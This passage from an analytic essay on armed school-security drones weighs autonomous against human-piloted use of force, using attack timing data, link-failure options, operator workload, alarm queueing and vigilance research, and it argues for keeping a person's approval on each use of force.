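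The arguments in this disagreement apply differently to schools. One company runs the drones from one city, so a regulator could inspect its pilots and training far more easily than those of 18,000 police agencies. But the minority's main argument is also weaker there. The board wanted to save the person police would otherwise shoot, whereas the school drone is mainly meant to save the attacker's victims. To save them, it would have to stop him sooner than the officers already on their way would, and it has never done so in a real attack.

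The strongest objection to a moratorium is that it might keep anyone from gathering the evidence needed to end it. A trial like the one the four supported would have recorded every use of the weapon and given the data to researchers. But much of the research can be done without a real attack. Independent testers could fill a school with actors, some carrying replica weapons and others phones, and have drone pilots respond to unannounced alerts with an inert spray. The testers could record how often the pilots hit the wrong person or missed a surrender, and whether they used force sooner than officers in the building. Until someone has done this, a moratorium on using the drones against students is more reasonable than either a permanent ban or the current pilot programs. Schools could still use the drones to show police where an attacker is.

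## Whether human control is too slow

The main argument for letting software act is speed. Marston told Blad that the response to a school shooting has "got to be instantaneous because these things are all over so fast". He was comparing his drones with the police, but the same reasoning applies to the people who pilot his drones. Police1's *Can drones help police stop school shooters?* collected readers' opinions of the system, and one reader argued that autonomous drones would be faster and more precise than remote pilots.

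The argument that human control is too slow starts from two claims that are largely right: an attacker does most of the harm in the first few minutes, and every step that waits for a person adds seconds to the response. The third claim, that software could save those seconds, is true of fewer steps than it seems. The fourth, that the lives saved would outweigh any extra mistakes the software made, depends on numbers that are mostly guesses.

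### How long attacks last and how soon police arrive

Blair and Schweit's *A Study of Active Shooter Incidents in the United States* (2014), written for the FBI, identified 160 attacks between 2000 and 2013 but established how long the attack lasted in only 63. Of those 63, 44 ended within five minutes, including 23 within two. At least 107 of the 160 attacks ended before police arrived and could engage the attacker. Similarly, 348 of the 597 attacks (58%) listed in City of Madison's *2000-2024 Active Attack Data* (2025) ended before police arrived. The attacker fled in just over half of those 348, and in the rest he killed himself or civilians stopped him.

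Police usually arrive quickly. Campus Safety Magazine's *FBI Report* (2014) gives a median response time of three minutes for attacks from 2000 to 2012. The police trainer Greg Ellifritz, drawing on Blair's research, writes that the median time from the first report to the end of the attack was also three minutes.

Purdue University's *Research reveals ways to stem growing active shooter tide* (2014) gives an average police response time of at least 10 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the three-minute figure. Purdue's figure looks more like the response time for violent crime in general. In a national survey that Blair and Schweit cite, police responded to reported violent crimes within 10 minutes only 53% of the time. The three-minute figure is more credible because it comes from records of actual attacks, although NCJA, an American criminal justice association, notes that those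 records are incomplete.

At schools the police may be faster still. In the four attacks that the FBI classed under education in 2024, on average police took 1 minute 48 seconds to respond and the attack lasted 3 minutes 18 seconds, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *FBI: Active Shooter Incidents Down 50% in 2024*. Three of the four attackers killed themselves before police arrived. Four cases are too few to generalise from, and the FBI's count may miss some. Riedman, in *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report*, recorded eight attacks at K-12 schools using the FBI's definition, while the FBI listed two at high schools and two at colleges.

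The harm in an attack also probably comes earlier than the attack's length suggests, which supports the speed argument. As people flee and lock doors, the attacker has fewer people to shoot. The 2025 shooting at Evergreen High School in Colorado lasted nine minutes, according to Denver7's *Evergreen HS shooter fired multiple rounds inside school*. But Locksmith Ledger's *School Shooting Study* reports that staff began a lockdown 42 seconds after the first shot, and that the attacker then spent nearly three minutes failing to get back into the building.

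### What a faster response is worth

In computer models of school attacks, a quicker response generally saves lives. Anklam, Kirby and colleagues (2015), in *Mitigating active shooter impact*, simulated a school with no security, with armed staff, with a police officer, and with both. Casualties were lower when someone armed was already in the building. But they assumed that a single armed person would instantly stop an attacker who entered the same room. Briggs and Kennedy (2016) think this may be too optimistic, given how often officers miss. The assumption would be even more optimistic for a drone with pepper gel.

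The *School Security SIMEX 20 6 After Action Report* (2020) describes an experiment in a virtual school. When a school resource officer was present, more students escaped or got behind locked doors, and there were fewer casualties. Teachers said they had closed their doors when they saw the officer nearby, so part of the benefit may have come from the warning. A drone with a siren might provide that part of the benefit without touching anyone.

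The most relevant model is of automatic equipment, though not drones. In *Investigating an Active Shooter Defeat System with Simulation and Data Farming* (2021), Lovejoy, McDonald and colleagues simulated 45,000 attacks on a school building at West Point with 340 people inside. Half the runs included a system of gunshot detectors, panic buttons, alarms and automatic door locks. Deaths rose as police took longer to arrive in the runs without the system, but police response time hardly mattered in the runs with it, because the locks kept the attacker out of most rooms. The system helped least when the attacker came in through the cafeteria, where many people shared one open space.

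The system's developers paid for this research, and the model was based on the assumption that people recognised the attack immediately with the system but took up to 30 seconds without it. The model also varied the police response time from 0 to 30 minutes, so it is little help in judging the value of saving five or ten seconds. Still, the results suggest that a door lock may be the most useful machine to automate. A lock that closes by mistake could trap someone on the wrong side, but it will usually do less harm than a drone that attacks by mistake.

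Evidence from real attacks also favours locks. SecurityInfoWatch's *School shooting study finds casualty risk tripled when doors were unsecured* reports on an analysis of 54 school attacks by the ALERRT Center, a police training centre at Texas State University. Casualties were three times as likely when doors were unsecured, and no attacker got through a working locked door by defeating the lock. A security industry endowment funded the study, and schools that lock their doors may be better prepared in other ways too. But the finding is easy to believe because the mechanism is obvious.

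Locking a door by hand also takes time. *Putting the Lock in Lockdown*, from the Rockefeller Institute of Government, describes tests in which people took 11.2 seconds to lock a door with a key and 6.6 seconds with a button. With the key, 31% failed to secure the door properly, compared with 5% with the button. Replacing a key lock with a button lock would save more than four seconds in each classroom, roughly the time a drone takes to fly 100 metres.

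### The company's targets

Mithril Defense aims to launch its drones within five seconds of an alert, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60, according to Police1. In 2025 The Washington Times gave the last figure as 50 seconds. The company presents these goals in demonstrations, but they have not been tested in a real attack.

If the drones met the 60-second target, they would stop an attacker about 48 seconds before police arrived at an average school in the FBI's 2024 figures, which could save several lives. But people would be flying these drones, so the gain would come from having drones in the building and isn't evidence for autonomy.

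Five seconds is hardly enough for the staff in Austin to check whether an alert is a false alarm. Either the drones launch before staff finish checking, or the five seconds are counted from the end of the check. Launching first would be sensible, because a drone in an empty corridor can still turn back without having hurt anyone.

### A time budget

CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) puts the drones' top speed in hallways at 50 mph, or about 22 metres per second. At that speed, a drone would cover 100 metres in about 4.5 seconds. A real route would take longer. If the drone starts from rest, accelerates and brakes at twice the acceleration due to gravity, almost stops at two corners and then stops in front of the attacker, the same 100 metres takes about 8 seconds.

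The table compares the timing of four hypothetical responses, in seconds after the first shot. In the first and third, people fly the drone and decide whether to use force. In the second and fourth, software does everything after the alert.

| Step | Piloted, teacher's alert | Autonomous, teacher's alert | Piloted, gunshot detector | Autonomous, gunshot detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the attack | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
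| Sending the alert | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Verifying it | 10 | 0 | During the flight | 0 |
| Launching | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Flying | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Identifying the attacker | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Deciding on force | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 32 | 18 | 9 |

Most of these inputs are guesses. The 24 seconds for noticing and alerting is less than the 42 seconds that Evergreen's staff took to begin a lockdown. The four seconds for the alert are enough to use a badge like the one in WUSF's *Seminole County school tests wearable panic button for campus emergencies* (2026), which a teacher must click eight times to start a lockdown. The school accepts this delay to prevent accidental lockdowns when someone bumps into something.

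With a teacher's alert, autonomy saves 19 seconds. Ten of those seconds come from skipping the check rather than doing it faster. They would be a real saving if software did the check as well as people do, but skipping it makes the drone more likely to attack an innocent person.

The piloted drone in the third column is 14 seconds faster than the autonomous one that launches only after a teacher raises the alarm. When a detector picks up gunfire, the pilots launch at once, and their colleagues check the alert while the drone is in the air. A person is still involved in any decision to use force. The detector works only after a shot is fired, so a school would still want panic buttons for a teacher who sees the gun first.

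When both drones have a detector, full autonomy saves another 9 seconds. Six of those are saved in identifying the attacker and deciding whether to use force, the steps where a mistake does the most damage. The table's figure of one second for software to identify the attacker assumes that the software can tell the attacker from a student who has picked up the attacker's gun.

A drone that operates autonomously only after an alert will still arrive late if the alert is late. In some of the attacks that the ALERRT Center studied, nobody started a lockdown until the attack was effectively over. Autonomy also doesn't get a drone through a closed door. About a quarter of the attacks studied began in hallways, where a drone has the best chance of reaching the attacker. About another quarter began outside, and a drone kept indoors might need someone to let it out.

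### The delay at Uvalde

The 2022 attack at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde involved one short delay and one very long one. The gunman entered the building at 11:33 a.m. and began shooting into two connected classrooms less than a minute later. The first officers entered about three minutes after he did. A Texas House investigative committee estimated that he had fired at least 100 of his roughly 142 rounds before they came in. A drone waiting in the hallway might have slowed him before he reached the children, so the three-minute delay is good evidence for the first part of the speed argument.

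A drone would have needed an alert, though, whether it was piloted or autonomous. There was time to send one, because the gunman crashed his truck and fired shots outside about five minutes before he went in. According to the committee, the principal tried to send a lockdown alert through an app but had trouble with the wi-fi, and frequent alerts about police chases in the area had made staff take them less seriously.

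Police killed the gunman at 12:50 p.m., 77 minutes after he entered. They had treated him as a barricaded suspect, although children were still in the rooms with him, and had spent part of the time looking for keys to a door that was probably unlocked. The company's drones could not have opened that door even if it was unlocked.

The long delay came from bad command decisions, which a faster machine would not have corrected. Drone video might have helped the officers understand what was happening, but they waited even though children were calling 911 from inside the classrooms. A supporter of autonomy could reply that an autonomous drone would not have waited for a commander. But someone would still have had to open the door for it, and it would then have been attacking a gunman in a room full of wounded children.

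In its account of the ALERRT study, Locksmith Ledger also blames Uvalde's habit of leaving doors unlocked and its failure to repair faulty hardware. A working lock might have kept the gunman out of the classrooms during those first three minutes, but no one can confidently claim that a drone could have.

### Races against human champions

There is good evidence that software can fly a drone as fast as the best human pilots. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel reported in *Nature* in 2023 that their autonomous drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. Swift used only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. Its best time for three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates was 17.5 seconds, about half a second faster than the best human time.

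In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in knockout races in Abu Dhabi. It used a single forward-facing camera and reached 95.8 km/h, about as fast as the school drones fly when they ram people.

Some of the company's pilots come from competitive drone racing, and software can beat people with that background, so it would be wrong to argue that software is too clumsy for a school corridor. But better flying saved little time in the races. Swift's half-second advantage was less than 3% of the race time. The same percentage of an 8-second flight through a school would be about 0.2 seconds, so the full second in the time budget favors software.

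A race track also lacks most of the difficulties of a school. The gates don't move, Swift and the human pilots had practised on the course, and a racing drone doesn't have to work out whom to chase. The company's digital replica would give software similar knowledge of a school's walls, but it can't show which doors are open or where students are running. Swift's developers acknowledged that a change in lighting could defeat its vision system and that the drone had not learned to recover from a crash, as human pilots can. Most of Swift's losses involved collisions. In a school, a collision at 50 mph could seriously injure a fleeing student.

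### Video delay and lost links

A racing pilot stands near the track, whereas the pilot of a drone at Deltona is about 1,600 km away. The drone compresses each video image and sends it by radio to equipment in the school, which passes it over the internet to a screen in Austin. The pilot's commands then travel back. The distance itself adds little delay, since light would cover a straight optical fibre of that length in about 8 milliseconds. Real cables are less direct, and compression, local radio and buffering usually add more delay.

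If the whole loop takes 200 milliseconds, a drone flying at 50 mph travels about 4.5 metres in that time, so the pilot is always steering slightly late. In 1993, Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware tested a similar delay by having people use a mouse to hit targets on a screen. Increasing the delay from 8 to 225 milliseconds made movements take 64% longer and roughly tripled the error rate. A trained pilot can partly compensate by predicting the drone's movement, but this is harder when the delay varies. Slowing down near people would help, but it would give up some of the speed that justified using the drone.

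Onboard software avoids most of this delay. In the *Nature* study, Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, compared with about 220 for expert pilots. Moving the pilot closer would also remove some of the delay, but not the pilot's reaction time.

If the link fails completely, the drone has to do something, and its designer must choose what in advance.

| When the link fails, the drone | Advantage | Danger |
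|---|---|---|
| Cuts its motors | It stops pursuing anyone | At speed, it keeps moving and may hit someone |
| Brakes and hovers | It is predictable, and the link may return | It may block an escape route or run out of battery |
| Returns to its box | It may regain contact on the way | It may fly into people who are fleeing |
| Follows and films | Police can find the attacker if the link returns | It may follow the wrong person |
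| Finishes the attack | The attacker cannot escape by jamming the signal | Nobody can call it off |

The best choice depends on what the drone was doing. If it was searching an empty corridor, it could reasonably carry on. If it was following an attacker whom a person had identified, it could keep filming him from a safe distance. In a crowd it should probably slow down and stop, because people fleeing a gunman will not be looking out for a drone.

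The best reason to let a drone finish an attack on its own is that its operator's signal could be jammed. If attackers learned that drones became harmless without a signal, some might bring a jammer. But a designer can make jamming harder with a second radio channel, or with an operator inside the building who can take over. Those measures would be worth trying before letting the drone hurt people unsupervised.

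A drone flying at 60 mph needs about 18 metres to stop if it brakes at twice the acceleration of gravity. If the link fails when the drone is 3 metres from the attacker, it will hit him a tenth of a second later unless it can swerve, even if it is programmed to stop. A pilot who approves a ramming run should therefore treat the last part of it as irreversible.

### Seconds against mistakes

The last step of the argument is that the seconds saved would be worth the added errors. Purdue's researchers found that attackers average three victims a minute. At that rate, the 9 seconds that full autonomy saves in the table would prevent 0.45 victims per attack, if the drone always stopped the attacker when it reached him. If it stopped him half the time, the figure would be about 0.23.

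Suppose, as before, that a network of schools receives 1,000 alerts without an attacker for every real attack. Suppose also that autonomous drones wrongly attack someone in an additional 0.5% of those cases compared with piloted drones. They would hurt five more innocent people for each real attack. Dividing 5 by 0.225 gives about 22, so autonomy would be worthwhile only if being shot is at least 22 times as bad as being sprayed or rammed.

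For pepper gel alone, many people would accept that trade, because gunshots often kill and the gel usually wears off. The speed argument is therefore better than it first appears, but it depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the drone stopped only one attacker in ten, being shot would have to be about 111 times as bad. If some of the five lost an eye, even 22 might be too generous to autonomy. However, an attacker with a rifle in a crowded cafeteria may shoot far more than three people a minute, which would strengthen the case for autonomy. Nobody has measured how often the drones would stop an attacker, or how many more mistakes software would make.

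The number of innocent alerts matters just as much. WUSF cites a report that people used Florida's mobile panic buttons 54,000 times, rarely for safety threats. Many of those uses were presumably requests for medical help, which should never launch a drone. If the drones responded only to a lockdown code or gunfire, there would be far fewer than 1,000 innocent alerts per attack, and the case for speed would be stronger. Piloted drones would also benefit.

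### Letting software fly while a person decides

One compromise is to let software launch and fly the drone and have a person decide on force. In the time budget with a gunshot detector, this would take 15 seconds, which is 3 seconds faster than the fully piloted drone and 6 seconds slower than the fully autonomous one. At three victims a minute, those 6 seconds could mean 0.3 more victims per attack. Accepting that risk seems justified while nobody knows how reliably software can identify an attacker.

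The compromise has other advantages not shown in the table. A pilot who is not steering round corners can listen to the teacher and watch the attacker's hands. The drone could also lose its signal briefly without crashing. And it could start its strobe lights and an ordinary siren as soon as it reached the attacker, while the pilot took the last few seconds to decide what to do next.

A similar system is already for sale. The Czech article *Dron, který dokáže zneškodnit střelce?* (Centrum.cz) describes an indoor drone from the American company Brecourt Solutions that stabilises itself and navigates without GPS, while a human operator does most of the flying. The company claims that the drone can start launching 0.2 seconds after a detection, but that figure does not include the time it would take to reach anyone. Brecourt is also developing a device that would jam an attacker's gun with tiny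 magnets. No independent test of the device is public. If it works, a wrong decision would more often damage a gun or a phone than harm a person.

The compromise works less well if the software also chooses which person the drone flies to. A pilot whose first view is a close-up of one student may assume there was a good reason to pick that student. To avoid this, the software should fly the drone to a place, such as the corridor where the detector picked up the shot, and leave the pilot to find the attacker there. This is a little slower, but it makes the pilot's decision more independent.

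The one decision about force that software should perhaps make by itself is to call it off. Suppose the attacker drops his gun while the drone is on its final run at 60 mph. With a 200-millisecond delay and a reaction time of 220 milliseconds, the drone would fly another 11 metres before the pilot's command took effect, and the pilot would probably need more than 220 milliseconds to recognise a surrender. Onboard software might react soon enough to turn the drone away. If it mistook some other movement for a surrender, the attacker would gain a few seconds, but the other two drones in the wave could still reach him.

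## Whether operators can keep up

The time budget assumed a full team waiting for a single attack. In practice, operators may have too many robots to run or receive too many alarms at once. They may also stop paying attention after several uneventful hours. More staff would help with the robots and alarms, but would leave each person with even less to do on a quiet day.

### How many robots one person can run

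Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can run without their performance falling. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two times:

FO = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must then spend on it. Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, is NT/IT + 1, where the added 1 is the robot the operator is dealing with while the others run alone. If a patrol robot can run alone for 30 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 30/10 + 1 = 4 of them. A pilot can hardly look away from a hand-flown drone, so its NT is close to zero and its fan-out is one.

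In this example, an operator can handle at most four robots. Each robot takes up 10 of every 40 seconds, so four robots leave the operator no spare time, and if two need help at once, one has to wait. If the operator needs another 5 seconds to remember what each robot was doing, fan-out falls to three. If a nervous guard checks each robot after 10 seconds instead of 30, fan-out falls to two.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a new model that accounts for nervous guards by separating how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots a person could run.

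Fan-out can also be high because the robots perform poorly. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time (NT), because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A guard could run a dozen slow patrol robots, but they would all reach an incident too late.

Estimates for real systems vary widely. Scholtz concluded in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators* that one person could feasibly control two semi-autonomous vehicles. *FleetScape* (2026) reports that inspection drones each needed attention about every 263 seconds. Launching a recharged drone took about 5 seconds, flying one by hand about 38 and replanning routes about 51. Those timings imply that one operator could handle roughly 9 to 12 drones. In field trials for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person supervised 100 ground and air robots, but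 *GURU* (2026) reports that the person's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

Neither the inspection drones nor the driving vehicles had to confront anybody. A pilot deciding whether a student is holding a gun or a phone cannot look away for 30 seconds, however well the drone flies itself. Better software can therefore greatly increase the number of drones one pilot can handle while they are travelling or filming, but that number will stay close to one while the pilot is deciding whether to use force.

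### Two people for one robot

Robin Murphy, an American roboticist who took rescue robots to the World Trade Center in 2001, thinks one person per robot may be too few. Her rule of thumb for a safe team is

people = vehicles + payloads + 1.

Under this staffing rule, a team needs one person for each drone, one for each payload (a camera or other equipment that someone has to attend to), and one more to look after safety. A drone with one camera therefore needs three people, and a wave of three such drones needs seven. Campus Guardian Angel's team of 11 is large enough to meet this rule.

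The rule reflects how hard it is to drive and look at the same time. Before 2001, researchers mostly assumed that one person could operate a robot and that the challenge was to get one person to drive several. In CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016), Murphy describes operators in exercises who rolled past a victim directly in front of the robot. She says later research by Jenny Burke showed that two people are nine times better than one, but she does not specify what improved ninefold, so the number may not carry over to other work. In a separate simulator experiment with eight individuals and eight pairs, the pairs finished their missions sooner, even though they spent time talking to each other.

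A mapped school corridor should be easier to follow on a screen than a collapsed building, but a school drone flies much faster than a rescue robot crawls, and its pilot has to search for a person who may be hiding. Assigning two people to each drone, one to fly and one to look, seems a sensible starting point when the drone can hurt someone.

Murphy doesn't oppose automation. In an interview with Unmanned Systems Technology, she said that without AI, neither one person nor five could get through the data from a disaster, which can reach 60 GB a day. She compares the best arrangement to a horse and rider. In *Best Practices In Human Operation Of Robotic/Unmanned Vehicles*, Fincannon, Jentsch and colleagues (2013) similarly recommend starting with a skilled team whose members have set roles, then adding vehicles that bring new abilities and reliable autonomy.

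### What American regulators allow

In the United States, a person needs a waiver to fly, command or act as visual observer for more than one small civil drone at a time. According to FAA guidance quoted by Rupprecht Law, automation doesn't change this.

The FAA now lets some police pilots fly four drones at once. Player and Stoltz (2026), who work for the drone maker Skydio, describe the waivers from the company's point of view in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*. The Las Vegas police received the first waiver in September 2025, and the New York Power Authority received a similar one in January 2026. In March the FAA set up a streamlined process and approved 12 more agencies, including the police in New York City and San Francisco. The drones generally stay within 200 feet of the ground or 50 feet of a structure, where crewed aircraft rarely fly.

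To limit the pilot's workload, Skydio has software do most of the flying. The software plans the route and lands a drone that runs low on battery or loses its connection. The pilot sees all the drones on one screen, can take manual control of any of them with a click, and can pause them all with a single command. DroneXL (2026) notes that Skydio did not publish the conditions of each waiver.

In the modest uses Skydio describes for emergency calls, a pilot sends a fresh drone to relieve one with a low battery, or sends a second drone to a new call while the first flies home. In both cases, only one drone is filming anything important. This fits the fan-out formula well, but it isn't evidence that one pilot can follow four emergencies at once.

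Research on CCTV gives some reason to doubt that operators can keep up with several screens. In a 1997 study for the British Home Office, Wallace and colleagues had people look for a target on one or more screens. Participants found roughly 85% of targets with one screen, 74% with four and 53% with nine. Modern video is sharper, but a police pilot watching four live pictures also has to talk to officers and sometimes fly a drone.

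When the FAA grants waivers, it mainly considers whether the drones can be flown safely, including for people on the ground. Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* quotes an official as saying that police agencies regularly "transfer the risk" from officers to bystanders when they ask for waivers. But a pilot could keep four drones safely apart and still misread what one of them was showing.

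Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* reports that the private security company Sunflower Labs, which makes a patrol drone called the Beehive, has a waiver that lets one pilot fly six drones at once. The company says each pilot can therefore support at least 18 installed systems, because each drone flies up to eight hours a day, a third of the time. That works for scheduled patrols, which the company can stagger. If the 18 drones flew at random times for a third of the day, more than six would need to be in the air about 39% of the time.

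Part 108, a broader rule the FAA proposed in August 2025 for drones that fly out of their operator's sight, may change these limits. Certified operators would need an operations supervisor and a flight coordinator, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the agency would judge plans to fly several drones case by case. The final rule has been under regulatory review since July 10, and the FAA has until December 7, 2026 to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). If drones that fly only indoors are exempt from FAA regulations, none of these rules limits how many a pilot in Austin may fly through a school corridor.

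### When alarms compete for a control room

A control room can run out of teams even if every drone has its own pilot, and an average workload figure can hide this. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one operator rescuing ten laboratory robots would be busy only 9% to 31% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that this average sets no upper limit on how many robots might need help at once or how long they might wait.

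Telephone engineers have dealt with the same problem for a century. The Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang worked out how often a caller would find every line busy, and his formula applies equally well to alarms and teams. Suppose a company protects 5,000 schools and each sends one alarm a month, spread evenly over 140 school hours. The control room receives about 36 alarms an hour. If a team spends ten minutes on each, the load is

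A = 36 × 10/60, or about 6.

On average, then, alarms keep about six teams busy. But alarms do not arrive at regular intervals, so six teams are not enough. With N teams, the share of alarms that find none free is given by the Erlang B formula:

B = (A^N/N!) ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^N/N!).

| Teams on duty | Alarms that find no team free | Time each team is busy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 79% |
| 6 | 26% | 73% |
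| 8 | 12% | 66% |
| 10 | 4% | 57% |
| 12 | 1% | 49% |

A real attack is as likely as any other alarm to come when every team is busy, so if the company had six teams, a school under attack would have about a one in four chance of finding nobody free. To cut that to one in a hundred, the company would have to double its staff, which would leave each team idle for half the day.

Straight Arrow reports that the four rooms Mithril Defense is building in Austin can hold six to eight teams. That is more than enough for the few schools the company now protects. Even with 50 schools, two teams would miss only about 0.2% of alarms. Operators would struggle to keep up if the company added schools faster than teams.

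The formula treats an alarm as lost if no team is free. In practice the alarm could wait, but with six teams the first would become free after about 100 seconds on average, which is longer than the company's 60-second target for stopping an attacker. A supervisor could shorten the wait by pulling a team off an alarm that already looked false.

Shortening the ten minutes spent on each alarm would help more than hiring. If teams averaged two minutes per alarm, six teams would miss only about 0.1% of alarms. Two minutes seems achievable when a button has gone off in someone's pocket. But rewarding teams for closing alarms quickly would be dangerous, because a team in a hurry might dismiss a real attack.

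### Hoax calls and other shared causes

Erlang's formula assumes that one alarm does not make another more likely. Hoax calls break this assumption. In the autumn of 2022, callers falsely reported shootings at schools in many American states, often at several schools in one state within hours. When police respond to such a call, a teacher who sees armed officers running towards the building may well press the school's panic button.

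If 20 such alarms arrived within ten minutes, about 14 schools would probably get nobody at first, because about half of the 12 teams would already be busy. This would barely change the monthly figures, since 20 is a tiny share of 5,000. But a student who was really attacked that morning would be much less safe than the 1% in the table suggests. An attacker could also make the hoax calls himself to keep the teams occupied.

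Other causes can produce a similar rush. A faulty software update might make gun detectors in hundreds of schools mistake umbrellas for rifles on the same day. One real attack can make nearby schools lock down. Even in an ordinary busy hour, if alarms came twice as fast as average, twelve teams would miss about 19% of them.

During a wave of hoaxes, software on each school's drones could respond without waiting for a free team. But letting the drones use force by themselves would be especially dangerous then, since nearly every alarm would be false and the corridors might be full of frightened students and armed officers. It would be safer to have the software launch a drone, find out what is happening and send the video to the police.

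A company can prepare for some of these waves by merging alarms from the same building, warning its teams when police report hoaxes nearby, and training other staff to check alarms in an emergency. It cannot assume that every alarm in a wave is false, so it should check each one very quickly and give priority to schools with gunfire or injuries.

### Long quiet watches

People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals. He had people watch a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15% of them in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

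CCTV operators have a similar job. In a 1999 guide to security technology in American schools, Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories wrote that most people's attention falls well below an acceptable level after only 20 minutes of watching screens. She was summarising experiments from about two decades earlier and gave few details, so 20 minutes is only a rough guide. Experience may help. When Fiona Donald and colleagues (2015) showed a 90-minute video to CCTV operators and novices, performance declined among novices and general operators but not among specialists.

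Drone supervisors get bored too. Mary Cummings and colleagues (2013) had 30 people supervise four simulated vehicles for four hours with little to do. The best performer paid the most attention, but some of the next best were distracted for about 30% of the time. This is mildly reassuring for a slow search, where a supervisor who looks away for a minute may not lose much, but less so for a robot about to ram someone, which the supervisor may have only a second to stop.

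Attackers are also easier to miss because they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to find tools in simulated luggage images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

An attack on any particular school is far rarer than that. Riedman counted eight attacks at K-12 schools in 2025, and the United States has roughly 130,000 such schools. At that rate, a network of 5,000 schools would have an attack about every three years. Each of its twelve teams would face one about every forty years, so most pilots would retire without flying at a real attacker.

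This is less of a problem for the staff in Austin than for a guard who watches a patrol robot's cameras all night, because an alert tells them when to pay attention. But after thousands of false alarms, the staff may expect the next one to be false too. Airports counter this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays their screeners check. A drone company could likewise send its teams unannounced alarms with staged video and have the pilots fly through the digital replica of the school, so that no real drone leaves its box.

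A person on the loop has the hardest job, because they must watch a robot that nearly always behaves well and recognise within seconds the rare moment when it doesn't. A distracted person can't veto a use of force they haven't noticed, so the vigilance studies support requiring human approval for each use of force rather than giving someone a right to veto it.

### Staffing limits and their cost

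Operator overload is partly the result of how many robots a company chooses to assign to each person. A company that puts one operator in charge of twelve robots could hire more operators, and a law could require this by limiting the number of robots per operator.

A single maximum number of robots per operator would be hard to set. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) stresses that the limit varies with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour, and that both too little and too much work can harm attention. A better law would set different limits for different tasks. It might allow a pilot four drones while software flies them and they only film, but require someone else to take over the other three when the pilot has to decide whether to use force.

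To stop alarms from piling up, a regulator would need to limit how often alarms come in when no team is free, measured in the busiest hours as well as across the month. Limiting the number of robots would not do this. Limits on how long anyone watches a screen without a break would help operators stay attentive.

The usual objection to adding staff is that it could raise the price and leave poorer schools without protection. This problem is more serious in smaller networks. If each team member costs $80,000 a year, going from six teams of 11 to twelve teams would add 66 people and about $5.3 million a year, or $1,056 per school in a network of 5,000. At the company's price of $8 per student per month, a school of 500 students would pay $48,000 a year, so the extra staff would add about 2%. In a network of 50 schools, adding a second team would cost each school $17,600 a year, or about 37%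 of that price.

The cost objection is therefore weak for a large network and serious for a small one. A state could reduce the problem by having several districts share a control room. Nobody has shown that the drones stop attackers, and the evidence for working door locks is better, so a poor school that could not afford the drones would not necessarily be less safe.

DroneXL argues that staffing has always been the bottleneck for police drones, and gives the example of Las Vegas, where the police have 13 rooftop launch sites and made more than 10,000 flights in 2025. A pilot for every site, day and night, would be expensive, but a city can share pilots between sites without asking any of them to fly four drones at once. Ten thousand flights a year is about 27 a day. If each lasted 20 minutes and they came at random, three pilots on duty, each flying one drone, could answer more than 99%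 of the calls. Calls bunch together on busy nights, so the city would need more than three.

Automation could also slightly reduce the staff a school drone team needs. If software flew the drones and one pilot oversaw a whole wave, the team of 11 would lose perhaps three people. Most of the others work out what is happening and talk to teachers and police, so flight software would not replace them.

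A pilot with less flying to do can watch the video more carefully, but may also lose track of what the drone is doing and be slower to take over. A review by Wong and Seet, cited in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), found that supervising more robots raises workload and can reduce awareness, while greater automation may encourage complacency. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* also describes software that used eye tracking and task behaviour to estimate whether an operator was aware of the situation, and was right 74% of the time in a simulated task with two robots. That may be accurate enough to prompt an operator to look again, but a system that used the estimate to decide whether a pilot was fit to approve force would be wrong about one time in four.

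The survey also describes Fleet-DAgger, a method that directs the operator's attention to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. This seems more useful than showing a guard twelve video feeds with equal prominence. But the method assumes that a supervisor can switch between robots immediately, and it ignores network delays. It also depends on the robot detecting that it needs help, so a drone that has picked the wrong student with high confidence will not alert the operator.

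## Experiments on human checks of machine decisions

When software identifies the wrong student as a target with high confidence, the last safeguard may be a person who must approve the use of force or can veto it. That person also makes mistakes, and may stop the drone when the software is right. In experiments, people often deferred to a machine's bad advice, though some groups were much better at resisting it than others.

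### When a check reduces errors

Suppose software makes the wrong choice in a share p of cases. A person checks every choice, catches a share c of the errors and wrongly overrides a share w of the correct choices. The error rate after the check is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)w.

The check therefore reduces errors only if

p·c > (1 − p)·w.

Suppose the software errs in 5% of cases (p), and the person checking it corrects 40% of its errors (c) but spoils 3% of its correct choices (w). In 1,000 cases, the software makes 50 errors. The person corrects 20 of them but spoils 28.5 of the 950 correct choices, so the error rate rises from 5% to 5.85%. The check would help only if w were below about 2.1%.

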